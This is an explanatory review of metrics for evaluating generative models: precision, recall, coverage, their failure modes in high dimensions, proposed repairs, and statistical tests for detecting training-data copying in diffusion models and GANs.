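As expected, precision was high and recall was zero at full truncation, and relaxing the truncation lowered precision and raised recall. With the clustering method of Sajjadi and colleagues, both rose instead. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues suspect that truncation packs so many generated images into a small region that some clusters contain no real images, which lowers the clustering method's precision score.

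They also compared four versions of StyleGAN. Version A was heavily truncated and made good but similar portraits. B was more varied and slightly worse in quality. C had the best FID and was more varied still, with hats and sunglasses, but some faces were distorted. D was about as varied as C, but nearly all its images were poor. B and D had almost the same FID, and A's was much worse. Precision and recall separated B from D. Recall rose and precision fell from A to C, and D had about the same recall as C but much lower precision. It's hard to think of a use for which D would be better than B.

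### Reading precision and recall alongside FID

Each combination of high and low values suggests a different symptom.

| Precision | Recall | What the outputs are probably like |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | Realistic and varied, though perhaps in the wrong proportions |
| High | Low | Realistic, but repetitive or missing whole kinds of image |
| Low | High | Varied, but often unrealistic |
| Low | Low | Often unrealistic, and missing much of the real variety |

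Sajjadi and colleagues found all four combinations of high and low precision and recall among 800 models trained on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothes. The models were GANs of seven types and variational autoencoders, an older design known for blurry images. The autoencoders generally had lower precision than the GANs, higher recall or both. "High" is relative, since even two sets of real images usually score well below 1 on the nearest-neighbour metrics.

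Recall can reveal missing variation even when FID is good. When Kynkäänniemi and colleagues tested BigGAN, a large GAN trained on ImageNet, its FID was quite good for lemons and broccoli, but its recall was very low. Photographs of lemons don't vary much, so a model can leave out most of the variation and still get a good FID.

FID can also reveal a problem that precision and recall miss. One form of truncation replaces a random subset of the intermediate lists with their average, so the model repeatedly draws the same average face among its normal outputs. Precision improved and recall rose slightly, which Kynkäänniemi and colleagues attributed to a quirk of the nearest-neighbour estimate. Judged by FID, the method was much less attractive than these scores suggested. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues concluded that recall measures only the extent of a distribution, not how the model spreads its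 samples within it.

Precision and recall also help in studying design choices. FID often varied by up to 14 per cent between consecutive training iterations of StyleGAN, so the researchers saved many snapshots of each training run and kept those that no other snapshot beat on both precision and recall. They then changed one part of the design at a time and retrained, and only because of this can the comparisons tie a symptom to a cause. Removing a layer meant to encourage variety raised precision but lowered recall. Turning off progressive growing, in which training starts with small images and moves to larger ones, made both worse. Designs with high recall tended to get better FID scores.

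### Two numbers or a whole curve?

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues argue that the simple definitions are enough to separate quality from coverage, and that a curve makes it unclear which point to use. Sykes, Simon and colleagues (2025) argue for the curve in *A New Perspective on Precision and Recall for Generative Models*. Their main objection is that the two numbers are estimates of the curve's extreme values, the highest precision at any recall and the highest recall at any precision. These values are often uninformative even when known exactly.

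For example, the model that makes too few 7s still draws every digit and nothing else, so its extreme precision and extreme recall are both 1, the same as a perfect model's. If the real and generated data each follow a bell curve, both values are also 1 however far apart the curves are, because neither curve ever reaches zero. Sykes and colleagues describe a case in which the real data are white noise and the model always makes the same photograph of a dog with a little noise added. White noise could in principle produce any picture, so the extreme precision is 1, although the dog looks nothing like typical noise.

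In practice, nearest-neighbour precision falls as two bell curves move apart, because the balls around a limited sample miss the far tails. The metric is therefore useful partly because it is a poor estimate of the quantity it is meant to measure. The tails are also the hardest part of a distribution to learn about from samples.

Sykes and colleagues also repeated the truncation experiment with StyleGAN2. At full truncation, nearest-neighbour precision stayed high, but their other estimates of extreme precision fell to 0, which they consider correct. If precision is meant to measure the quality of individual images, a model that repeats one flawless portrait should get a high value. But if it is meant to measure how much of the model's distribution overlaps with the real one, the value should be 0, because a single repeated image has zero probability under the real distribution.

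For those who want a summary of the curve, they discuss four options:

- The area under the curve runs from 0 to 1, but it gives the same value to a model with high precision and low recall as to one with the reverse.
- The F₈ and F₁/₈ pair avoids this, but each value depends on a single point of the curve, so it can miss changes elsewhere.
- Precision at a recall of 5 per cent, and recall at a precision of 5 per cent, are less sensitive to the tails than the extremes. For the model that makes too few 7s, however, both are still 1.
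- The point that divides the area under the curve in half reacts more to wrong proportions.

Precision-recall curves are well justified in theory but difficult to estimate. Sykes and colleagues tested their methods on Gaussian distributions fitted to image features, for which they could compute the true curve. The overlap between their own nearest-neighbour curve and the true one, where 1 is a perfect match, fell from about 0.9 in two dimensions to about 0.3 in 50. Real encoders produce features with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. No method was best in every test.

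Different estimators can even disagree about whether fidelity or variety is worse. In another experiment, Stable Diffusion 3.5, a diffusion model, generated 40,000 reference images of a "butterfly" and 40,000 comparison images of a "blue butterfly". The standard nearest-neighbour method gave a precision of 0.65 and a recall of 0.21, so the main loss seemed to be variety. A version based on Coverage gave a precision of 0.14 and a recall of 0.42, so the main loss seemed to be fidelity. Nobody knows the true values. Recall should fall, since blue butterflies are only some butterflies, but the backgrounds also changed, which may explain the loss of precision.

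### Three numbers from information theory

*A Unifying Information-theoretic Perspective on Evaluating Generative Models* (Fox, Swarup and Adiga, 2025) shows that several nearest-neighbour metrics estimate the same kind of quantity, based on the ratio of the model's probability density to that of the real data at each point. Coverage is roughly the share of real images where this ratio is at least 1/*k*. The density metric is roughly the average of this ratio over the real images.

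That average weights the ratio by the real density, but the ratio also divides by the real density, so the two cancel and leave the model's total probability, which is 1. This holds for any model whose outputs all lie where the real data have some probability, however small. Density therefore tends to 1 for all such models, good or bad, as the number of samples and *k* grow. Fox and colleagues note that Density can still be meaningful when every model has the same number of samples.

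They propose three numbers, all of which are 0 for a perfect model:

- Precision cross-entropy measures how improbable the generated samples are under the real distribution, compared with real samples. It is the average of log(1/real density) over generated samples, minus the same average over real samples.
- Recall cross-entropy is the average of log(real density/model density) over real samples. It is large when the model rarely makes things that are common in the real data.
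- Recall entropy compares how spread out the two distributions are. It is the average of log(1/model density) over generated samples, minus the average of log(1/real density) over real samples, and is negative when the generated samples are too alike.

Three of the models of handwritten 1s from the discussion of FID each had an FID of 0.25, but these metrics, calculated exactly with natural logarithms, distinguish them.

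| Model | FID | Precision cross-entropy | Recall cross-entropy | Recall entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leans 0.5 too far right | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Slants vary half as much as real ones | 0.25 | −0.38 | 0.81 | −0.69 |
| Slants vary 1.5 times as much | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.13 | 0.41 |

The second model's precision cross-entropy is negative because its 1s are more typical than real ones.

With real images, the densities are unknown, so Fox and colleagues estimate them from nearest-neighbour distances in DINOv2 features. They started with 100 generated images for each of ImageNet's thousand categories and removed 100 categories at a time. Recall cross-entropy and Coverage changed sharply, while recall entropy stayed fairly steady. When they raised the guidance to make the images within each category more alike, recall entropy was the only measure of variety that changed much. Recall entropy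 therefore helps distinguish missing categories from repetitive images, which both fall in the "high precision, low recall" row of the earlier table.

### Precision and recall for text

The same ideas apply to text, given a text encoder. Researchers adapted nearest-neighbour precision and recall to language models in 2024. *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text* (Wang, Manole and colleagues, 2026) takes a different approach that also accounts for proportions. Its fidelity metric is based on the average distance from each text to the nearest reference text, and its diversity metric is based on the extra distance the texts would have to move to match the whole reference set in the right proportions. A set of texts about only one of ten topics would have high fidelity, because each text is close to some reference text, but low diversity, because most would have to move to other topics.

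In tests on academic papers and Wikipedia articles, diversity rose steadily as the researchers added topics, while fidelity mostly showed no clear trend. To test the metrics on synthetic training data, they had a language model write seven datasets of new problems from small samples of GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. The samples ranged from 0.1 to 10 per cent of the original training problems. When the researchers trained a small language model on each dataset, its accuracy on the GSM8K test had a correlation of 0.973 with diversity but no statistically significant relationship with fidelity. This doesn't show that fidelity is unimportant for training data, because there were only seven datasets and the researchers deliberately varied only diversity.

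## How reliable are fidelity and coverage metrics?

The simplest way to check a fidelity or coverage metric is to apply it to data where the right answer is obvious. For example, removing half the categories from a set of real samples should lower coverage but leave fidelity unchanged. Researchers have published many small tests like this, often to show that an existing metric fails and a new one doesn't. Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, collected these tests, added some of their own and ran twelve metrics through all of them. They concluded that "all current generative fidelity and diversity metrics are flawed".

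### Six pairs of metrics and fourteen checks

The twelve metrics form six pairs, each with one metric for fidelity and one for coverage. All of them use distances between samples, but they define the region of the real or generated data in different ways.

- Precision and recall use nearest-neighbour balls around the real and the generated samples respectively.
- Density and Coverage use only the balls around real samples.
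- Integrated α-precision and β-recall use one large ball instead of many small ones. If the smallest ball that holds 30 per cent of the real samples also holds 30 per cent of the generated ones, and the same is true at every other percentage, α-precision is 1.
- Precision Cover and Recall Cover count a ball as covered only if it contains several samples from the other set.
- Symmetric precision and recall each do the calculation twice, once with balls around the real samples and once with balls around the generated ones, and keep the lower value.
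- Probabilistic precision and recall give every ball the same radius and replace the yes-or-no test with a probability that falls with distance.

Each check compares two artificial distributions, normally with 1,000 samples from each. Räisä and colleagues wrote the pass criteria into their code, so nobody had to judge the results by eye. Most checks have a "purpose" criterion, which requires the metric to move in the right direction, and a "bounds" criterion, which requires it to come within 0.05 of 0 or 1 in extreme cases.

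In one check, the real data follow a bell curve and the generated data follow the same curve shifted left or right. As the shift goes from far left, through zero, to far right, the metric should rise and then fall. To pass the purpose criterion, its value at zero shift must be at least 0.2 higher than at either end, and no value may exceed the one at zero shift by more than 0.1. To pass the bounds criterion, it must be close to 1 in the middle and close to 0 at the ends. The metric must meet each criterion in 1, 8 and 64 dimensions, with its values averaged over ten runs.

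A few more criteria test whether the metric's value stabilizes as the number of samples grows, and whether it stays the same when the units of one variable change. Each metric was tested against 30 criteria in all.

### Results

| Pair | Fidelity metric, purpose (of 14) | Fidelity metric, bounds (of 13) | Coverage metric, purpose (of 14) | Coverage metric, bounds (of 13) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision and recall | 8 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
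| Density and Coverage | 8 | 8 | 5 | 7 |
| α-precision and β-recall | 6 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Precision Cover and Recall Cover | 4 | 5 | 4 | 8 |
| Symmetric precision and recall | 5 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Probabilistic precision and recall | 9 | 2 | 7 | 2 |

These counts are not a ranking, because the checks overlap and some matter more than others for a given use. But all twelve metrics passed on the purpose criterion in only two checks, the shifted bell curve and a version of it with an extra variable that is the same in both sets.

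Every coverage metric failed the mode-collapse check of whether it measures what it is meant to measure. The check uses real data with two modes that gradually move apart and generated data with one wide mode that covers both. Coverage could reasonably stay high, because the wide mode reaches all the real data, or fall, because fewer generated samples land where real ones are common. Räisä and colleagues accepted either result as long as it was the same for any number of data dimensions, but no metric met this condition.

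All twelve metrics also failed to stabilize as the dataset grew. Räisä and colleagues increased the real and synthetic datasets from 100 to 10,000 samples and allowed each metric to vary by up to 0.05 after the first 1,000. Many metrics were still changing near 10,000. Ordinary decisions, such as whether to delete records with missing values, change the size of a dataset and so change the metric.

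The metrics' failures on bounds checks make it hard to judge a model on its own. In several checks in 64 dimensions, the best α-precision a model could get was about 0.5, a score that indicated bad data in lower dimensions.

Räisä and colleagues turned the results into a checklist for people planning an evaluation.

| Question | Advice |
|---|---|
| Do you need to know whether a model is good, and not just which model is best? | No current metric is suitable |
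| Does the size of your dataset depend on how you prepared it? | Find out how the metric changes with size |
| Does it matter if the model drops, merges or invents modes? | Prefer precision and both probabilistic metrics |
| Do you need robustness to outliers? | Avoid precision, recall and symmetric precision |
| Do you need to find a difference in one dimension among many? | No current metric is suitable |
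| Do you need to tell whole numbers from continuous ones? | No current metric is suitable |
| Might the real and generated data lie on separate surfaces close together? | Prefer α-precision and both symmetric metrics |
| Might one distribution have a complicated shape or surround the other? | Avoid Precision Cover and prefer β-recall |

If several metrics remain, they recommend computing all of them to see whether they agree.

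### Objections to the checks

Some may object that the checks use artificial data. Räisä and colleagues reply that artificial data let them test one property at a time and know the correct value in advance. They add that a metric that fails in many simple settings is unlikely to work in complicated ones. This is a reasonable warning, but failures on toy distributions don't show how often a metric fails on the features of real images.

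Some of the checks may be irrelevant or badly designed, as Räisä and colleagues accept. But they point out that every metric failed so many checks that a critic would have to discard a large share of them before any metric passed. Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2025) reran the checks in *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* and found small problems that partly support this criticism. Their own coverage metric failed one bounds criterion with a value of 0.947, just below the threshold of 0.95. Seven of the 360 original results also changed because the code chose different random numbers in each session.

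Räisä and colleagues accept that a metric can be useful without being perfect, and they worry that reviewers might reject good new metrics for failing a single check. But they argue that users still need to know which flaws could affect their case. Real data can contain several of the difficulties at once, and one of them may be enough to make a metric uninformative.

### Oversized balls

Many of these failures come from the balls, which take in a great deal of empty space around outliers.

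Salvy and colleagues found an extreme case in published samples from RESFLOW, an older generative model trained on CIFAR-10. Its Density was 2.47, although a perfect model averages 1. Of the 50,000 real images, 48,373 had no generated images in their balls, while four had more than 10,000 each. Those four were odd: a ship in a nearly uniform grey image, a cat on an object of the same colour, a horse that seems to have two legs, and a toy ship on a stand. When Salvy and colleagues limited the size of the balls, Density fell to 0.00.

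Vashist and colleagues show that the problem can arise without an outlier. Their real set is the five corners of a regular pentagon, each at a distance of 1 from the centre. Their generated set is the five corners of a slightly larger pentagon, rotated so that they point between the real ones, plus a point at the centre. With *k* = 1, each real ball has a radius of 1.18, the distance to the next corner. The central point therefore falls inside all five balls, although no real point is near it. Each outer generated point falls inside two, so precision is 1. Every real point also falls inside a generated ball, so recall is 1. Coverage and both symmetric metrics are also 1, and Density is 2.5.

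Vashist and colleagues chose the size of the second pentagon so that the means and covariances match, which makes the Fréchet distance 0. The example has only eleven points, too few to be sure of a distribution, but it shows exactly how two sets with no point in common can get perfect values.

### High-dimensional geometry

Distances add up contributions from every dimension, so a large difference in one dimension can have little effect on the total. In one check by Räisä and colleagues, the real and generated data are six standard deviations apart in one dimension and have the same distribution in up to 1,000 others. With 1,000 matching dimensions, two real samples are typically about 44.7 apart, and a real and a generated sample about 45.1. The one differing dimension is enough to separate the two sets almost perfectly, but it barely changes the distances used to build nearest-neighbour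 balls. All twelve metrics failed the "purpose" criterion in this check.

Another check uses two cubes with sides of length 1, shifted so that they share 20 per cent of their volume, which makes the correct fidelity and coverage both 0.2. In one dimension this takes a shift of 0.8, but in 64 dimensions a shift of 0.025 along each side is enough, because the overlaps along each side multiply. That shift moves each point by a total distance of 0.2, while two random points in the same cube are typically about 3.3 apart, so the cubes are almost identical when compared by distances. Räisä and colleagues suspect that this is why no metric came near 0.2.

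The hypersphere check shows how the balls can produce opposite results in equivalent cases. The real and generated data lie on the surfaces of two spheres with the same centre but different radii, and the real sphere has radius 1. The surfaces never touch, so fidelity and coverage should both be 0 when the radii are clearly different.

In 128 dimensions, two random directions are nearly always close to perpendicular. By Pythagoras, two random points on the real sphere are therefore about √2, or 1.41, apart. With 1,000 points, the third nearest neighbour is typically about 1.23 away, which gives the radius of a real ball. The balls around generated points have a typical radius of about 1.23*r*, where *r* is the radius of the generated sphere. A real and a generated point are typically √(1 + *r*²) apart.

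| Generated radius | Typical distance between a real and a generated point | Radius of real balls | Radius of generated balls | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.12 | 1.23 | 0.61 | about 1 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 1.80 | 1.23 | 1.84 | 0 | about 1 |

When the generated sphere is smaller than the real one, its points fall inside the balls around the real points, so precision is perfect and recall is 0. When it is larger, precision is 0 and recall is perfect. A developer who trusted these numbers would diagnose a loss of variety in the first case and a loss of realism in the second, although the generated data miss the real data completely in both.

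Density reaches about 200 in high dimensions for the same reason. With *k* = 5, a generated point that lies inside nearly all 1,000 real balls contributes about 1,000/5 = 200.

Symmetric precision and recall fix this problem because they take the lower of two calculations, which is 0 in both rows. They were the only pair to pass the check, but they failed many of the basic checks.

### Distorted photographs and larger samples

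Vashist and colleagues tested the same weaknesses on real images. They encoded 5,000 photographs from LAION, a large collection of web images, with Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, then added noise to the compressed versions before decoding them. The noise visibly damaged the pictures, but Precision, computed on DINOv2 features, stayed at 1.00 at all six noise levels, and Coverage never fell below 0.99.

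The test's design favours this result, because the reference set contained the original of each damaged photograph. A damaged photograph only had to stay within the ball around its own original, whereas a generative model's outputs have no originals in the reference set. When Vashist and colleagues repeated the test with ImageNet photographs and Inception features, precision fell slightly to 0.96 at the highest noise level, and Density fell from 1.13 to 0.93.

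They also replaced the generated set with real ImageNet photographs, to simulate a perfect model, and increased their number from 10,000 to 50,000 while keeping 10,000 reference images. With *k* = 1, recall was 0.52, 0.49 and 0.50 at the three sizes they tried. Vashist and colleagues count the lack of change as a failure of the metric, because a larger sample leaves each reference image with closer neighbours. Räisä and colleagues instead want a metric to stop changing as the generated set grows, which is the better standard for judging the model rather than one particular batch of its outputs. A perfect model's recall here is about 0.5, so a score of 0.5 does not by itself mean that half the data is missing.

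A test with unbalanced categories casts more doubt on recall as a metric. Vashist and colleagues gradually increased 100 of the 1,000 ImageNet categories from 10 to 90 per cent of the generated set. The other 900 categories shrank to a tenth of the images, but recall rose from 0.711 to 0.740.

### Proposed repairs

Salvy and colleagues' Clipped Density and Clipped Coverage keep the balls but limit the influence of each one. Clipped Density caps each ball's size at the median and each generated image's contribution at 1, so that a few very typical images can't hide a bad one. If two generated images each contribute 3/2 and a third contributes nothing, ordinary Density is a perfect 1, but with the cap it is 2/3. The result is then divided by the value that real data would get, and cut off at 1.

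Clipped Coverage counts how many generated images fall in the ball around each real image, up to *k*, and converts the average to a score that should equal 1 − *x* when noise replaces a fraction *x* of a perfect model's images. In a test with CIFAR-10 photographs and pure noise images, it followed this line, unlike the seven other coverage metrics tested. But noise images are very easy to recognise, so the test doesn't show that a score of 0.4 means "40 per cent good" when the errors are subtle.

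The cut-off at 1 can also hide that a model's images are more concentrated in the most typical regions than real photographs are. On ImageNet, a version of the diffusion model DiT with strong guidance got a Clipped Density of 1.00, but its value before the cut-off was about 1.6 times that of real data.

Clipped Density passed 19 of the 30 criteria in the checks by Räisä and colleagues, compared with 18 for ordinary Density in the original results. Clipped Coverage was the first coverage metric to pass the mode-collapse check by design. Both still failed the checks involving a hypersphere, overlapping cubes, a difference in a single dimension and rounded numbers.

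*Chamfer distance.* Vashist and colleagues replace the balls with average distances between nearest images. Fidelity is the average distance from each generated image to its nearest real image, and coverage is the average distance from each real image to its nearest generated one. Lower is better for both, and 0 is perfect. The two pentagons score 0.72 and 0.66. Both distances rose steadily as the photographs became more distorted, and the coverage distance rose when 900 categories shrank. Each distance belongs to one image, so a developer can also look up the images with the largest distances.

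The distances have no fixed scale, however, so they mean little on their own. In the experiment where real ImageNet photographs stood in for a perfect model's output, the fidelity distance was about 10.6. The hypersphere example shows a more serious weakness. With 1,000 points in 128 dimensions, a perfect model's points are about 1.20 from their nearest real neighbour. A model that always produces the exact centre of the sphere is only 1.00 away from every real point, so it beats the perfect model on both fidelity and coverage. Vashist and colleagues scale the features to equal length in their main comparison of models, which rules out this exact case, but their experiments don't show how much a similar effect could improve the scores of bland, average images.

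*CADMA* (2026) proposes capacity-aware coverage, which pairs real and generated images one to one. A generated image can be paired with a real image only if it lies in that image's ball. The metric is the largest possible number of pairs divided by the number of real images.

In an example with 1,000 real digits, 100 of each kind, and 1,000 from the model that makes too few 7s, the generated set has ten 7s and 110 of every other digit. At best, 900 of the other digits and ten 7s can be paired, so the main value is 0.91. If every real digit has at least one generated digit in its ball, ordinary Coverage is 1, and the gap of 0.09 is a separate score for under-supplied regions. Another score counts the surplus, here the 90 extra digits of other kinds. The under-supply score falls back towards zero when a mode disappears completely, and the loss then shows up only in the main value.

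In four tests with a known correct trend, two on artificial data and two on CIFAR-10, the metric's average error was 0.027, compared with 0.035 for Clipped Coverage and 0.209 for ordinary Coverage. The experiments cover only images. Most use *k* = 70, and results are reportedly stable between 40 and 80, but the comparison of published generators on larger datasets uses *k* = 20, outside that range.

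Poor fidelity can lower both capacity-aware coverage and Clipped Coverage. When the real and generated sets are the same size, every noise image takes the place of a useful one and leaves a real image without a partner. Better fidelity can therefore raise coverage. *CADMA* reports that DiT's coverage rose from 0.786 to 0.826 when guidance strength increased from 1.5 to 4, although strong guidance normally reduces variety. The crowding appeared in the surplus score, which rose from 0.042 to 0.145.

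### Planted defects

Another way to test a metric is to damage real data and see whether its score changes. In *The limits of reconstruction fidelity and evaluation in medical image synthesis*, Seyfarth, Frisch and colleagues (2026) did this with lung CT scans and chest X-rays, in 233 settings. They shifted the brightness, degraded the image quality, deformed the anatomy, introduced breaks between CT slices, removed part of the variation and inserted copies of other patients' images. They applied each kind of damage at four strengths.

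For each metric, they compared both the damaged images and the undamaged originals with the same reference set, and repeated this 20 times in most tests with different random selections. To guard against chance, they counted a defect as detected only if the typical change was in the expected direction, its 95 per cent interval lay entirely above zero, and that change was larger than the variation between clean sets of real images.

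No metric detected every defect, and whether a metric detected a given defect depended on the encoder. Combining FID with another metric sometimes predicted the severity of the damage better than FID alone, but Seyfarth and colleagues chose these examples after seeing the results, so the combinations need further testing. They also describe an earlier brain-scan study by Deo and colleagues in which some metrics improved when the researchers removed rare anatomical groups.

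The diversity metric that Wang and colleagues proposed can be misleading for text. Suppose a language model always produces the same meaningless string, and the encoder places it equally far from every reference text. No reference is nearer than any other, so the extra distance needed to match the whole reference set is 0, and a model with a single output gets the best possible diversity value. Real gibberish won't be exactly the same distance from every reference, but it can come close if it is far from all of them. Its fidelity value would be terrible, so anyone reading a diversity value has to check fidelity too.

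### What a difference between two values supports

A difference in recall between two models is meaningful only if both values come from the same encoder, reference set, *k* and number of samples. It also has to be larger than the variation in recall across repeated samples from one model and across sets of real images.

Even then, the size of the difference is hard to interpret. Vashist and colleagues used real photographs as the generated set and reduced it from 1,000 ImageNet categories to 500, 250 and 100. Recall fell from 0.71 to 0.56, 0.45 and 0.36, which ranks the four sets correctly. But the drop was not proportional to the share of categories removed, since recall fell by only 0.15 when half were gone and was still 0.36 when nine tenths were gone.

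Equal values are even weaker evidence, because recall hardly changed when 900 categories shrank to a tenth of the images. Before concluding that two models have the same coverage, an evaluator can introduce the suspected defect into real data and check that the metric changes. For example, they can remove most of the 7s from a set of real digits. If the metric doesn't change, it can't show that either model makes enough 7s.

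If it does react, and a metric with different weaknesses gives the same result, the evaluator can reasonably say that B reproduces less of the variety this encoder captures than A does. Räisä and colleagues' results do not support the claim that B's coverage is good, or that it is 45 per cent.

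## Can output metrics notice a model that copies its training data?

FID, precision and recall all give better scores to generated samples that resemble real data, and copied training images resemble it as closely as possible. A model that stored a few thousand training images and returned one at random each time would therefore score very well on all three, even if the metrics used a better encoder.

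Vashist and colleagues scored real ImageNet training photographs as if they were a model's output, which shows how well a model that copies its training data would do. Measured against all 1.2 million training photographs, FID was 4.13 for a random 10,000 of them, 1.37 for 30,000 and 0.85 for 50,000. Yang and colleagues report an FID of 1.68 for 50,000 real validation photographs, so a model that copies its training set can get a lower, and therefore better, FID than real photographs it has never seen.

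A low Fréchet distance to unseen test images doesn't rule out copying. In *On the Closed-Form of Flow Matching*, Bertrand, Gagneux and colleagues (2025) trained flow matching models, which are closely related to diffusion models, on between 10 and 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, using the same 34-million-parameter network each time. They measured the Fréchet distance to test images using DINOv2 features. The distance was over 1,000 for the model trained on 10 images and low for the one trained on 1,000 images, even though the latter was still copying. The samples moved substantially away from their nearest training images only when the training set reached about 3,000 images.

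Comparing the distance from a model's outputs to its training images with their distance to the test images does little to reveal copying, though a copying model might be expected to match the training images better. Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, tracked both distances while a model trained on 2,048 CIFAR-10 images went from making new pictures to making copies, and found almost no gap at any stage. The training and test images come from the same distribution and the two sets are close to each other, so by the triangle inequality any set of outputs is about equally far from both.

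### Distance to the nearest training image

A test for copying needs the training set and a held-out set of real data as well as the generated samples. Meehan, Chaudhuri and Dasgupta (2020), in *A Non-Parametric Test to Detect Data-Copying in Generative Models*, measure how far each generated sample is from its nearest training example, and do the same for each held-out example. If the model has learned the true distribution, this distance is larger for a random generated sample than for a random held-out example half of the time. They treat a share well below half as evidence of copying.

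Suppose four held-out digits are 4, 5, 6 and 7 units from their nearest training digits, and four generated ones are 1, 2, 3 and 8 units away. If each generated digit is paired with each held-out one, the generated digit is farther from its nearest training digit in 4 of the 16 pairs, a share of 0.25. Four digits of each kind are too few to draw a conclusion from, but with 500 of each, the same share would be 13.7 standard deviations below a half. The test result, called *Z*, would then be −13.7. A large negative *Z* suggests copying.

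A model can copy in some regions and do badly in others, and the two effects can cancel in the average. Meehan and colleagues therefore split the data into clusters and test each one. For an autoencoder trained on MNIST, *Z* was −8.5 in one cluster and +3.3 in another. *Data-Copying in Generative Models* (2023) argues, however, that copying can also happen in regions too complicated for clustering to isolate.

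*How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?* (Alaa, van Breugel and colleagues, 2021) presents an authenticity metric, which estimates the share of samples that the model invented rather than copied. The metric checks samples one at a time and counts a sample as a copy if it is closer to its nearest training example than that example is to any other training example.

One study used an authenticity metric, which detects copying of training data, to evaluate a competition in which 16 teams generated artificial intensive-care records. The winning entry only added random noise to real records. It did well on precision and recall but was one of the least authentic entries.

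However, the rule is too strict to read literally. With training examples at 0, 1 and 5, a new sample at 0.6 counts as a copy of the 1, because it is 0.4 away and the next training example is 1 away. The rule flags any sample that forms a mutual nearest-neighbour pair with a training example. With plenty of data, it flags two thirds of a perfect model's samples when there is one feature, and about half when there are very many. A perfect model's authenticity would therefore be between about 1/3 and 1/2. Alaa and colleagues take an authenticity of 0.4 on hospital data to mean that 60 per cent of patients may have had personal information exposed, which doesn't follow.

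When Stein and colleagues replaced the training set with test images, which the models could not have copied, both metrics barely changed. They suspect that the clustered version of *Z* mostly reflects a loss of variety and that authenticity mostly reflects fidelity. They recommend searching directly for near-identical pairs of generated and training images, although this is laborious and needs tuning. Their own search found copies from most models trained on CIFAR-10, but no conclusive evidence of pixel-level copying on ImageNet, portraits or bedrooms.

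### The swap test

*The Null Is the Hard Part* gives an example in which *Z* wrongly indicates copying. The real data follow a bell curve in ten dimensions, and the model samples from a narrower curve. Its samples concentrate near the centre, where training examples are also densest, so they are on average 1.77 from the nearest training example, compared with 2.14 for held-out data. The resulting *Z* of −9.8 is strong evidence of copying according to the test, although the model had no access to the training set.

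The alternative is a swap test. Its null hypothesis is that, given the generated samples, the labels "training" and "held-out" on the real images are interchangeable. The test works as follows:

1. Take equal numbers of training and held-out images, and compute a statistic for how much closer the generated samples are to the training images.
2. Shuffle the two labels among the real images and compute the statistic again. Repeat this 199 times.
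3. Count the shuffles that gave a value at least as large as the original, add 1 and divide by 200. This is the p-value.

If the held-out images are a random split from the same pool as the training images, a model that is independent of its training images gets a p-value of 0.05 or less at most 5 per cent of the time. This is exact for any statistic and any sample size. In the ten-dimensional example, the narrow model is as close to the held-out data as to the training data, and its p-value is 0.91. A model that copies a fifth of its samples from the training data gets 0.0005, the lowest p-value possible with 1,999 shuffles.

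The choice of statistic still matters. The researchers trained 29 generators on CIFAR-10 images and counted a sample as a copy if its distance to a training image was within a quarter of the typical spacing between real images. Four generators copied heavily, 24 copied almost nothing, and one was borderline.

| Statistic | Compared with | Copying models detected (of 4) | Other models flagged (of 24) |
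|---|---|---|---|
| *Z* | Normal curve, as originally proposed | 4 | 10 |
| *Z* | Shuffled labels | 4 | 5 |
| Share of samples whose nearest real image is a training image | Shuffled labels | 4 | 7 |
| Number of near-duplicates | Shuffled labels | 4 | 0 |

Most of the models flagged with shuffled labels are correct detections of overfitting. Their samples lean slightly towards the training images but are not copies. Counting only near-duplicates separates copying from this milder overfitting, and is also more sensitive to rare copying. When the researchers planted 10 copies among 500 samples, the count detected them in all five repeats, while *Z* and the nearest-image share needed about 50.

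The recommended statistic is a refinement of the count that adds up the number of distinct training images copied at every threshold up to the quarter spacing. For the diffusion models it gave these results:

| Training images | Copies among 500 samples | Distinct images copied | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 483 | 96 | 0.005 |
| 200 | 401 | 128 | 0.005 |
| 500 | 103 | 74 | 0.005 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 2 | 0.13 |
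| 1,000, trained three times as long | 24 | 21 | 0.055 |
| 2,000 | 0 | 0 | 0.32 |

The longer-trained model is the borderline case, with a p-value that fell to 0.02 when the researchers took the held-out images from unused training data instead of the official test set.

Thirteen of the generators were GANs and variational autoencoders, and none produced a copy in 500 samples. One GAN was trained on only 50 images, and 83.6 per cent of its samples were closer to a training image than to a held-out one, yet the recommended statistic gave 0.56. The researchers explain that a diffusion model best meets its training objective by reproducing the training points, while a GAN only has to produce a matching distribution. These were small networks, though, and Stein and colleagues cite earlier evidence that GANs can copy CIFAR-10 images.

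### Copies in Stable Diffusion

Nobody can draw a random held-out split for a large public model after it has been trained, so the swap test's guarantee has to be assumed. The same researchers instead tested 61 individual images that Stable Diffusion 1.4 is known to reproduce for certain prompts. Only 39 of 1,826 generated pictures were pixel-level copies. Most reproduced the layout, so the test measured similarity with a network trained to detect copied images.

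Testing whether a generated picture resembles its supposed source more than it resembles random images gave 596 false alarms among 2,365 control images, because any picture that matches an image's caption will resemble that image. The researchers therefore compared each suspected image with control images and the pictures generated from their captions. With the expected share of false discoveries held to 5 per cent, this confirmed 36 of the 61 suspected images. Using each image's most similar picture instead of its median one confirmed about 46, because the model copies some images only occasionally.

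A test can also miss copying if it compares each generated picture with only one image. Stable Diffusion 2 reproduces templates, such as a photograph of a room that appears in the training data with many different floorings. When the researchers compared each picture with the single image matched to its caption, they confirmed copying for none of 164 images. Yet 1,184 of the 1,576 pictures closely resembled some image on the list.

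### Repeated images that are not copies

As the training set grows, a model may pass through an intermediate stage between copying and making new images. In *Memorization to Generalization*, Pham, Raya and colleagues (2025) trained diffusion models on gradually larger datasets and checked whether the generated images duplicated training images or one another. Images that the model generated repeatedly but that were not in the training set peaked at this intermediate stage. One was a shirt with a single sleeve, made by a model whose training shirts had two sleeves or none. A copying test would pass these images because it only checks for matches with the training data.

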